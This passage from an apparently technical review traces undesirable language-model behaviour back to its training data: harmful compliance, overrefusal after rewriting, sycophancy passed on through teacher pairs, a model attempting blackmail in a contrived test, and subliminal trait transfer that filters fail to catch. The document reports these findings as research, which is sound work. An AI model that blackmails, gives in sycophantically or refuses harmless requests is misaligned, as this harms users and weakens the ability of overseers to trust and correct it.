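Switching also has an effect that doesn't depend on the ranking. Switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the harmful rate to 5.0% and accuracy on a test of school mathematics from 72.5% to 68.5%, whereas removing 30,000 random pairs made no clear difference to either. Random switching may weaken preference training, leaving the model closer to the earlier checkpoint, which refused harmful requests but was worse at mathematics. Removing the pairs selected by the probe lowered the harmful rate by 3.8 points more than removing random pairs, and switching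 them lowered it by 3.3 points more than switching random pairs. The ranking therefore mattered about equally in both tests, and the extra benefit of switching could have come from the effect that switching has on any pairs.

The two tests also involve different counterfactuals. Removing a pair estimates what would have happened if the prompt had never been in the preference data. Switching it estimates what would have happened if the grader had preferred the refusal, which is the more natural comparison if the suspected mistake is a wrong label. However, training on 30,000 pairs in which the refusal is preferred might suppress harmful compliance whatever had caused it. Removal is therefore better evidence of where the behaviour came from, although switching is better evidence of how to repair it.

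### Rewriting the responses

Rewriting and removal had different effects in the three-step run and in the tests of safety refusal by Luo and colleagues. Their main experiments concerned abstention, or declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples and used influence functions to rank the examples by how much giving them more weight should encourage abstention. They then selected the top 1,600, which should encourage it most, and the bottom 1,600, which should discourage it most. They kept the data in the same order in every run.

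Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. The researchers also tried replacing the selected responses with statements declining to answer, and the table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model then declined.

| Model | Original data | Random rewritten | Top rewritten | Bottom rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
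| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten, but not with the number deleted. The bottom examples included confident answers to questions that the model should have declined, so rewriting the responses could reverse their effect on the model. Luo and colleagues also tried selecting the examples whose activations most strongly indicated an unanswerable question. Rewriting those increased abstention only a little, probably because many of the responses already declined to answer. Similarly, switching the labels on a preference pair should help only if the accepted response is the wrong one.

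Rewriting can also overcorrect. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the top examples for safety refusal in OLMo 2 7B, the HarmBench score rose by only 0.018, while the score on XSTest, which penalises refusing harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting random examples barely changed the XSTest score. Switching the labels of a preference pair adds no new text, so it isolates the label's effect better than rewriting does.

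### Pairs, a cluster or a faulty grader

The retraining tests do not show that 30,000 particular pairs caused the harmful compliance. The researchers chose that number, and removing only the judge's top 3,000 pairs more than halved the rate. Removing pairs selected by different rankings also reduced the rate greatly, so no single set of pairs has to be removed to lower it.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried a larger unit, the model that wrote the responses. They removed every pair containing a response from any of the four models most over-represented among the top-ranked pairs. With the best of the rankings, the harmful rate fell to 1.2%. But the four models had written the accepted responses in about 92,600 pairs, nearly a quarter of the dataset. Only 1.1% to 1.4% of each model's accepted responses were in the top 3,000 pairs, compared with 0.8% for the dataset as a whole. Removing the different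 models identified by other rankings also lowered the rate considerably. Since Xiao and Aranguri didn't compare these results with removing four models at random, the evidence that those particular models were responsible is weak.

A cluster is more informative than a list of pairs because it describes what the pairs have in common: a harmful request, an accepted response that complies and a rejected one that refuses. The missing safety criterion in the grading explains what the cluster doesn't, which is why the dataset contains so many of these pairs, much as a careless editorial policy could explain both of publisher A's documents. The missing criterion affected the model only by determining the pairs' labels, so it isn't an additional cause to list beside them.

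A ranking of pairs is enough for a developer who wants to repair OLMo 2, but the grading fault is the most useful answer for one who will build another dataset, because removing bad pairs from one dataset does not prevent them in the next. Ai2 (2026) reports that researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced part of a similar loss of safety in OLMo 3 to pairs in its newer preference dataset that favoured compliance.

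Some developers have changed the labelling procedure itself. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving the judge a separate safety prompt for grading responses from a safety dataset. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a safe response ranks above an unsafe one if the request is harmful, and a helpful response ranks above a refusal if the request is harmless. The rule for harmless requests guards against the excessive refusals that Luo and colleagues produced.

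To test the grading fault directly, a developer could regrade OLMo 2's original responses with a safety criterion, rebuild the pairs and repeat DPO. Xiao and Aranguri did not do this. Switching labels approximates it for the selected pairs, but a new grader would also change which responses appear in the pairs. Rating the whole dataset with the judge cost $500, which suggests that regrading would be affordable. If the harmful rate stayed well above zero after regrading, the fault would be only part of the cause, and the developer would have to look at the prompts, the pool of models or the earlier stages of training.

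Harmful compliance is also a favourable case, because the pairs that encourage it are fairly easy to recognise. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that interventions on OLMo 3's preference data restored refusals but only partly reduced invented web links and flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions. Rosser and Lee found in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that filtering often has very little effect on broader habits.

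## Assistant habits in OLMo 3 that survive data filtering

Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, looked for the documents that gave OLMo 3 7B various habits during supervised fine-tuning, removed them and trained again. They had expected this filtering to work. To make repeated training practical, they used a small version of the fine-tuning stage. They started from the checkpoint at the end of midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the official data with the same mixture of categories.

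They studied seven habits: using bold text and similar formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's views, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Few of these are harmful, but a developer would face the same difficulty removing an equally broad harmful habit. A language model scored each trained model's answers to 100 questions per habit.

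### Removing the highest-ranked documents

Rosser and Lee ranked all the documents for each habit with four kinds of method:

- A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each document and rated how much it might encourage the habit, even indirectly.
- A probe, here a simple classifier of activations, measured how much a document resembled responses that showed the habit strongly.
- An activation method compared the change that fine-tuning made to the model's activations on a document with the change it made on questions that bring out the habit.
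- EK-FAC, the approximation from the shutdown case, estimated influence from gradients.

Some runs removed the top 10% of documents and others the top 25%, and each was compared with removing the same number at random. Refusals fell clearly more than with random removal. For the other six habits, none of the methods reliably did better than chance. The probe seemed to reduce the ethical frameworks habit, but that run had largely failed to turn the checkpoint into an assistant, and its scores for the other habits were low too.

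The retrained models told users that their feelings were valid as often as before, even though the researchers had removed 10% of the documents. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern", so the removed 10% could easily have included them all. For the habit of presenting both sides, the researchers also removed more and more documents in the judge's order. The habit gradually declined, but no faster than when they removed documents at random.

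### The same methods on a planted source

To check whether the methods were simply bad at finding causes, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 of the 12,000 documents to remove.

| Method | Bad advice removed | Ordinary conversations removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
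|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe worked well here, so the earlier failure doesn't mean that these methods never work. EK-FAC removed 191 more pieces of bad advice than the activation method, but the model trained on the remaining data gave about twice as many misaligned answers. As with the career advice, the number of bad examples a method finds is a poor guide to how much of the cause it has found.

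This was a much easier problem, however, because the bad advice made up half of the data, a reader could recognise it, and training on the ordinary conversations alone did not produce the behaviour. The control shows that the methods can find a concentrated cause, but not that they would detect a faint signal spread through the whole dataset.

### Habits without the obvious documents

Rosser and Lee also trained the checkpoint on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Every habit except refusal appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker than with the full data. Coding problems, which have nothing to do with politics or ethics, are therefore enough to produce a political lean or a tendency to present both sides. When the researchers supplemented the coding data with the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25%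 for refusal, the model began to refuse. Because removing those documents also reduces refusals, this is good evidence that they cause the behaviour.

Bold text should be the easiest habit to trace because its markers are visible in the documents. The researchers deleted every bold marker from the training data and changed nothing else, but the share of answers containing bold text did not fall.

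A reader who tried a quick replication with help from the AI model Claude got a different result. Removing the bold markers from the right documents, not only from the coding data, did reduce bold text. The reader also found that the checkpoint used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original study, possibly because the questions were different. The reader warned that the replication could contain subtle errors, so it doesn't refute the original result about bold text, but that result needs to be carefully replicated before anyone relies on it.

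### Taught everywhere or already there

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the habits that survived filtering. Fine-tuning may teach them through faint signals in nearly all the documents. Or the checkpoint may already have learned one or more assistant personas that include the habits, and fine-tuning on almost any assistant-like text may activate those personas.

Filtering can't separate these explanations. Suppose each of the 25,000 documents strengthens a habit by one unit, and the model shows the habit consistently once its strength passes 10,000. Removing a quarter of the documents leaves a strength of 18,750, so the habit persists, and no ranking can beat a random one because every document contributes equally. Now suppose that any 500 assistant-like documents are enough to call up a persona that already has the habit. The habit again persists after a quarter of the documents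 are removed. The coding experiment can't separate the explanations either, since the coding documents could carry the faint signal or call up the persona.

A better test is whether the checkpoint has the habits before fine-tuning. This is hard to measure because the checkpoint often fails to stay on task. Only 14.5% of its responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 49% for the small fine-tuned model and 98% for the official one. When Rosser and Lee counted only usable answers, or began the checkpoint's reasoning with "Okay,", its scores moved towards those of the fine-tuned model for every habit. The gap disappeared for some habits but remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the three that coding data had brought out only weakly or not at all.

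In another test, they cut off a fine-tuned model's response just before a habit appeared and had the checkpoint continue it. The checkpoint went on to show most of the habits, but not refusal or validating feelings. The persona explanation therefore fits the generic habits well. Validating feelings is harder to explain, because fine-tuning seems to have taught it but filtering did not remove it. A faint signal in many documents would account for both facts.

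The researchers then started from a checkpoint from before midtraining, which gave a usable answer only 0.6% of the time, even with the "Okay," prompt. If midtraining had created the persona, fine-tuning from this point should have less of it to draw out. They had to train four times as long to get a coherent assistant, but it had mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better, particularly when they removed 10% of the documents to reduce the habit of validating feelings, and training on coding data alone fell further short of training on all the data. These differences support the persona explanation, but midtraining can't be the only source of the habits, since they also appeared without it.

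### Changing who wrote the responses

One can also keep the prompts and change the teacher, the model that wrote the responses. A habit learned from signals in the responses should change with the teacher, while a habit the starting model already has should remain. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, using either the original responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 or new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

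When trained on Gemini's responses, the model tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to attempt blackmail in a contrived test scenario. These traits largely disappeared when it was trained on the original responses to the same prompts instead. The researchers also tried two other teachers, and the trained models' scores tended to follow their teachers'. A third trait, expressing distress when a user keeps saying that the answer is wrong, hardly depended on the teacher.

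The researchers then changed only part of the data. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the responses mentioned a date. Using the original responses for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion about the year, whereas dropping the 734 prompts had almost no effect. The same two changes to 540 prompts that led to role-play had the same effects on blackmail. This may be because, when the prompts are dropped, the model still extends what it learned from Gemini's other responses, while the original responses teach it a different way to respond.

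A removal test would have suggested that the date prompts had no role, while a switching test makes them look decisive. Both results are correct because Gemini's responses elsewhere in the data are a redundant cause, which can take effect when the removed responses are not replaced. Nobody has yet reported the same switch for OLMo 3's habits. If OLMo still presented both sides of every question whichever model wrote its fine-tuning data, that would strongly support the persona explanation.

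### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

OLMo 3's preference stage provides a clearer example of a habit that depends on the teachers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 factual questions and 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?". OLMo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

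In about half of the preference pairs (125,000), Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate above 32%. Training only on the other large group, for which GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half of the increase.

Nothing in the data looks like sycophancy. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations in the dataset, and the model did not give up a correct answer in any of them. A judge found that 5.9% of accepted responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the accepted one only 10.6% of the time.

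Filtering did little to reduce sycophancy either when Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs using Xiao and Aranguri's probe, which had worked on harmful compliance. They also selected the 25,000 pairs that should encourage sycophancy most, by measuring how much a prompt asking for it would shift the model towards the accepted response over the rejected one. With OLMo's training settings, training on these pairs increased sycophancy no more than training on 25,000 random ones. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to reproduce the full increase, so one could delete more than 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy.

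Swapping the teachers' roles had an enormous effect. With Qwen3-32B's responses accepted, the two-teacher pairs produced a rate of 35%. With Qwen3-0.6B's accepted, they produced 0.6%. To see why the roles matter, suppose we see two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and must guess which one came from the accepted teacher, *C*, and which from the rejected teacher, *R*. If $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that each teacher gives to a response, the odds that *C* wrote $y_1$ are

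$$\frac{p_C(y_1)/p_R(y_1)}{p_C(y_2)/p_R(y_2)}$$

A model that learns to predict the labels therefore learns to score a response by how much more likely *C* is than *R* to write it. For sycophancy, Blank and colleagues approximate this by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the teachers' rates of sycophancy. Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, so the value is 3.1 with Qwen3-32B as *C* and Qwen3-0.6B as *R*, and −3.1 with the roles swapped. Two equally sycophantic teachers would give 0. Across 15 models they trained with different pairs of teachers, this value accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy.

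The formula doesn't explain how the student extends what it learned to situations where users object, which almost never occur in the training data. Larger models also tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so swapping the roles reverses both differences. Finding out which property of the teachers matters would require teachers of equal ability that differ in sycophancy.

Other studies suggest that preference training isn't always the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models on three sycophancy benchmarks and found that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had largely established the behaviour and that preference training often added little. The choice of teachers may explain part of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues tested Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from a pool of models, and found that the rate fell slightly during DPO. The rate more than doubled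 when they regenerated the responses with the two Qwen teachers.

The signal may also be less diffuse when people rather than models supply the preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preferences and found pressure to agree with the user in particular areas, depending on the topic and on whether the user's claim was valid. Filtering could work better on such data than on the Qwen pairs.

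### How unrelated text can carry a trait

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from text that seems unrelated to the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe how Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal, had it write number sequences, removed explicit references to the animal and trained a student on the rest. The student acquired the preference. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters.

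Let Δ be the small change that training on the trait made to the teacher's parameters. On some unrelated text, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how fast each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its parameters move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is

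$$\Delta^\top \bigl(\eta\, J^\top J \Delta\bigr) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

which can be zero but never negative, whatever the text is about. If the teacher acquired the trait by a small step down the gradient, the student's step takes it in the same direction or leaves the trait unchanged.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The strength of its liking for owls is *a*, and its output on number sequences is *a* + *b*. The teacher starts with both parameters at 0, and training on owls raises its *a* to 0.2, so its output on numbers also rises to 0.2. A student that starts from the same point and learns to match this output raises both parameters equally, to 0.1, and so acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls. A student that starts at *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0 lowers its output from 0.3 to 0.2 by reducing both parameters by 0.05. Its *a* falls to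 0.25, so its liking for owls weakens.

The proof covers only one small step, but Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the result over a whole training run. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same parameters and learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs, which were unrelated to digits, using images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% by chance. The gradients for copying and for recognising digits were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive at 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this overlap from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the three outputs just as well.

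In a similar experiment, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports an accuracy of 75% when teacher and student shared their initial parameters and 9.5% when they didn't. Tang and colleagues got a less clear-cut result with small language models, which they trained on a teacher's number sequences. They counted the runs in which the student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control model. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of runs met this criterion, and the median increase in the preference among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different initial parameters and had trained on data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A shared starting point therefore makes the effect much stronger, but it isn't necessary, because 19% is still far above chance.

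Results also differ on which training methods produce the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found it only with LoRA and an optimizer such as Adam, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the parameters with simple gradient descent.

### The teacher as the causal unit

These experiments suggest why individual documents can be poor causal units even when the training data causes a trait. Suppose the effects of 10,000 documents on a trait vary randomly, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.2. About 48% of the documents would weaken the trait, but the combined effect of all 10,000 would be about 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so the trait would reliably appear. Another 10,000 documents from the same teacher would have a similar total effect, while documents from a teacher without the trait would have an average effect of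 0.

In this example, a method that measured every document's effect exactly could more than cancel the trait by removing the 1,000 documents that strengthen it most. A filter's failure therefore doesn't prove that no selection would work. Even if removing certain documents did eliminate the trait, that wouldn't make them its source, because removing the documents that happen to push hardest in one direction would also change a model whose teacher had no trait.

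Sometimes the signal is in the collection as a whole rather than any single document. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a teacher used each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. Reading the sequences one at a time would never reveal the signal, because each is too short to show the teacher's number frequencies.

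Filtering can fail even when the filter is given a description of the hidden trait. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports that such filters flagged less than 6% of the examples, and that models trained on the rest usually still acquired the trait, including models from a different family than the teacher.

By Yablo's test, the teacher is a more proportional cause than any particular set of documents. OLMo 3's sycophancy depended very heavily on which teacher wrote the accepted responses and little on which 75,000 of the two Qwen teachers' pairs it trained on. In preference training, the cause has to be the pair of teachers together with their roles, because supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Much of the effect of Qwen3-32B's responses therefore came from their contrast with Qwen3-0.6B's.

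The measured effect of a teacher depends on which replacement it is compared with. Swapping the teachers' roles reduced OLMo 3's sycophancy from 35% to 0.6%, well below the 12% it had before preference training, so the swapped pairs trained the habit away. The difference between the two arrangements therefore exaggerates how much the original one added. A comparison with two equally sycophantic teachers would measure this more fairly. Teachers can also be redundant causes, since replacing one may have little effect if others in the pool have the same habit.

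How a teacher model acquired a trait can affect how much of it the model passes on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference for an animal at either the start or the end. Both groups of teachers preferred the animal about equally, but those trained on documents with the statement at the start passed on much less of the preference.

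## Learning in stages in a small network and in language models

The causal units so far have come from outside the model. Documents, publishers and teachers exist before training starts, and researchers choose where a method such as SOURCE cuts a run into segments. Training might also have natural boundaries at developmental transitions, when the model's internal solution changes quickly. The three-step run had no such transitions, but *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learns in stages.

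### Animals first, then mammals, then dogs

The network learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It has two linear layers, so it multiplies the input by one table of parameters and the result by another. Every batch contains all eight items, and training lasts 10,000 steps. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

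Andrew Saxe and colleagues had earlier worked out why. If the initial parameters are small, the network learns each distinction almost independently, and the strength of a distinction at time *t* is

$$g(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/g_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

where $g_0$ is its initial strength, τ sets the unit of time, and *s* measures how much of the pattern in the data the distinction accounts for. The strength stays near zero, rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at *s*. Broad distinctions have a larger *s*, so they rise sooner and faster.

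Suppose the three distinctions have *s* equal to 4, 2 and 1, each starts at 0.001, and τ is 1. The first goes from 10% to 90% of its final strength between times 0.76 and 1.31, the second between 1.35 and 2.45, and the third between 2.35 and 4.55. The first stage is nearly over when the second begins, but the second and third overlap. The stages are real, but the formula is smooth, so there is no exact moment when one ends.

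### How "dog" helps "sparrow" and then hurts it

Early in training, the dog example helps the network learn about sparrows, but later it interferes. To see why in a simplified case, suppose the network can't yet tell dogs from sparrows, so it gives the same three numbers for both, one each for "animal", "mammal" and "bird". The correct answer is (1, 1, 0) for a dog and (1, 0, 1) for a sparrow, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

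If the shared answer is (0, 0, 0), the loss on the sparrow is 1. One step on the dog with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the answer to (0.1, 0.1, 0), which lowers the sparrow's loss to 0.91 because both are animals. After more training on both, the shared answer settles at the average, (1, 0.5, 0.5), and the sparrow's loss is 0.25. Another step on the dog now changes the answer to (1, 0.55, 0.45) and raises the sparrow's loss to about 0.30. Once the network can fully distinguish the two, training on the dog no longer affects its answer for the sparrow.

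Lee and colleagues found this change of sign in the actual network with an influence measure computed throughout training, and with a separate mathematical derivation. They also trained the network without the dog and compared its loss on the other items at each point in training. The three methods gave similar curves. Lee and colleagues chose the settings of the influence measure that best matched the retraining results, so the agreement between those two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, but the derivation had no such settings to adjust.

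A score that adds up an example's effects over the whole run can hide these changes. In the simplified version, one of the dog's steps lowers the sparrow's loss by 0.09 and the other raises it by about 0.05. TracIn would report roughly the difference, which might be accurate as a total but would not show that the dog had both helped and hurt.

### Influence over nearby models

The measure that Lee and colleagues used is the Bayesian influence function. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, developed a version that works at any checkpoint. It doesn't need the classical formula's assumptions, which a half-trained network usually violates. Instead of a single set of parameters, it considers many models close to the checkpoint $\theta^\star$, with probabilities

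$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \ell_i(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^\star \rVert^2\Bigr)$$

so that models with a low training loss are more likely, and γ keeps them near the checkpoint. The influence of example *i* on example *j* is then

$$-\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\ell_i(\theta),\, \ell_j(\theta)\bigr)$$

The covariance is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. Giving example *i* more weight then favours models with a low loss on *i*, which also tend to have a low loss on *j*. A negative influence therefore means that *i* helps the model learn *j*.

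Suppose there are only two nearby models, equally likely. The first has a loss of 1 on the dog and 2 on the sparrow, and the second has losses of 3 and 4. The covariance is 1, so the influence is −1. If we add 0.1 to the dog's weight, the first model's probability rises to 55%, and the expected loss on the sparrow falls from 3 to about 2.9. This change is close to 0.1 times the influence.

A program samples nearby models by repeatedly taking a gradient step, adding random noise and pulling the parameters back towards the checkpoint. Kreer and colleagues report that the method predicted retraining about as well as the best classical approximations. They acknowledge that sampling is difficult in neural networks and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose γ, which helps define what the method measures. Lee and colleagues also saw the sign changes with the damped classical formula, so the finding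 depends more on measuring influence throughout training than on using the Bayesian version.

### Why influence can peak during a transition

Lee and colleagues predicted sudden changes in influence from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well. According to the theory, solutions compete on both accuracy and simplicity. With *n* training examples, the most probable solution is roughly the one with the lowest

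$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where *L* is its average loss and λ, the learning coefficient, measures its complexity.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20. The simple solution is more probable until there are about 14,400 training examples. The odds shift from ten to one in its favour at about 14,100 examples to ten to one against it at about 14,600, so a gradual increase in data produces a fairly sudden switch to the complex solution.

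During a switch, the nearby models fall into two groups, called phases, with the old solution in one and the new solution in the other. Let π be the probability of the new phase. If $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the covariances within the old and new phases, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the amounts by which the average losses on the two examples fall from the old phase to the new, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j) = (1-\pi)\,C_0 + \pi\, C_1 + \pi(1-\pi)\, d_i d_j$$

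The first two terms are the within-phase part, and the third is the between-phase part. The third term is zero when all the nearby models are in one phase, since no difference between phases can then make the losses vary together. It is largest when the models are evenly divided between the phases, because π(1 − π) peaks at π = 0.5. It is also larger for examples whose losses differ more between the phases.

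The table gives an example with $C_0 = C_1 = -0.5$, $d_i = 3$ and $d_j = 2$.

| | π = 0.05 | π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Within-phase part | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Between-phase part | 0.285 | 1.5 |
| Covariance | −0.215 | 1.0 |
| Influence | 0.215 (harmful) | −1.0 (helpful) |

The figures at π = 0.95 are the same as at π = 0.05, so example *i* goes from harmful to helpful and back to harmful during a single transition.

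But this formula doesn't fully explain the small network. The dog's influence on the sparrow peaked when the network began to separate mammals from birds, and it was harmful. Learning that distinction lowers the loss on both animals, so $d_i$ and $d_j$ are both positive and the between-phase part should make the dog helpful. The harm fits the shared-answer example better, which corresponds to influence within the old phase. The theory also describes what happens as the amount of data grows, whereas this network trains on the same eight items throughout. Lee and colleagues call the link between their Bayesian theory and ordinary training the main theoretical gap in their work.

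### Removing "dog" for 100 steps

If influence depends on timing, removing an example at different times should have different effects. Lee and colleagues removed the dog for 100 steps, starting at a different point in each run, and added up the differences in the loss on the cat over those steps. Removing the dog hurt learning of the cat most near step 3,000, when the dog's measured influence was most helpful, and improved it most near step 6,000, when the influence was most harmful. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier because the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats.

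The test confirms the timing of the influence, but it measures only the immediate effect. The dog returned to the training data after 100 steps, and training continued. Because each item has a separate input, the network can eventually fit the other items exactly with or without the dog. The dog affects how the network learns about the cat, but its leave-one-out effect on the cat's loss is close to zero if training continues long enough. To explain a harmful output from a finished model, one would need to know whether the effect of a training window lasts.

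### Brackets and repeated patterns in language models

Lee and colleagues then measured influence between types of token in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa. The two soon began to interfere with each other, probably because the model had started to distinguish them. Later in training, opening and closing brackets could help each other if they were square, curly or angle brackets, but parentheses did not.

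The clearest transition involved repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", a model can predict that "B" will follow. Language models do this with induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Lee and colleagues trained another model of the same design and saved it every 100 steps to track how these heads formed. They tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. Influence between tokens in the second halves of different sequences rose sharply as the induction heads formed, but influence involving the first halves hardly changed.

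A further experiment tested whether timing had a lasting effect. The researchers trained a model with three million parameters for 15,000 steps, multiplying the loss on repeated patterns by four during one 500-step window. Every run used the same initial parameters and data order. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. With it, they formed as early as step 5,000 if the window began at step 4,000 or 5,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented them from becoming stable, and at step 2,000 it made little difference.

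This is better evidence for natural stages than the dog experiment, because some of the effects lasted well beyond the window. *Patterning* (2026) builds on the same idea and argues that changing the data at the right point in training can steer the final network. But Lee and colleagues changed the weight of every repeated pattern in a window, so their result concerns a type of data at a particular time and doesn't show that any particular text caused the transition.

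### Whether a transition has its own data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) found that the documents used during a transition were not especially important. They adapted influence functions to score training samples by their effect on a single component, using only that component's parameters, and applied the method to induction heads in four Pythia models. Removing at most 10% of the samples, chosen by influence, delayed the heads' formation, while removing random samples made almost no difference. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code.

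These samples were spread evenly over the steps the researchers examined. Replacing them with influential samples from other steps worked about as well, but replacing them with random samples did not. When the researchers randomly masked 95% of the samples, the induction score still rose noticeably. Models with influential samples removed or repeated ended up with similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the samples mainly change how fast the heads form, and that the heads' eventual formation is a collective property of the data.

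It is therefore easier to tell when the transition happens than when its causes act. Repetitive text causes induction heads to form, and giving it extra weight has different effects at different points in training, but the particular texts the model trains on during the transition could mostly be replaced by others.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained models on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that multiply and then add, and the test had 200 problems that add and then multiply. They used MAGIC to score each block of 512 tokens. For a whole run of 30,518 steps, the calculation failed because the derivative it carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, enough to multiply it by more than 10⁵⁰ over the run, and 45% of the scores were too large for the program to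 represent. Limiting the growth gave usable scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2.

The researchers then scored separate windows of 100 steps, starting when the model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the test problems. The median correlation with retraining was at least 0.99 in three windows and at least 0.86 in the fourth, where the skill first appeared. Short windows therefore make attribution more reliable, even when they don't coincide with a transition.

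When the researchers changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the ranking of individual blocks changed almost completely, with correlations below 0.1. The importance of each type of data was more consistent. Two types, worked examples and simple facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. The model solved no test problems when the researchers deleted the worked examples from the point where the skill appeared, but it solved 148 when they deleted the same amount of random data instead. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably explains part of their importance.

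### Smooth curves and apparent jumps

A smooth training curve doesn't rule out sudden transitions. Suppose a model learns 100 skills one after another over 1,000 steps, and each skill lowers the total loss by 0.01 within ten steps. The total loss then falls in a straight line, although every skill appears suddenly.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such transitions with a method called POLCA. It divides each change in the parameters into movements along separate directions and estimates how much each movement changed the loss on each example. For a direction *b* (a list of numbers with unit length), the main term is

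$$\bigl(b \cdot \nabla \ell(x; \theta_t)\bigr)\,\bigl(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\bigr)$$

to which POLCA adds a correction for curvature. It then groups examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

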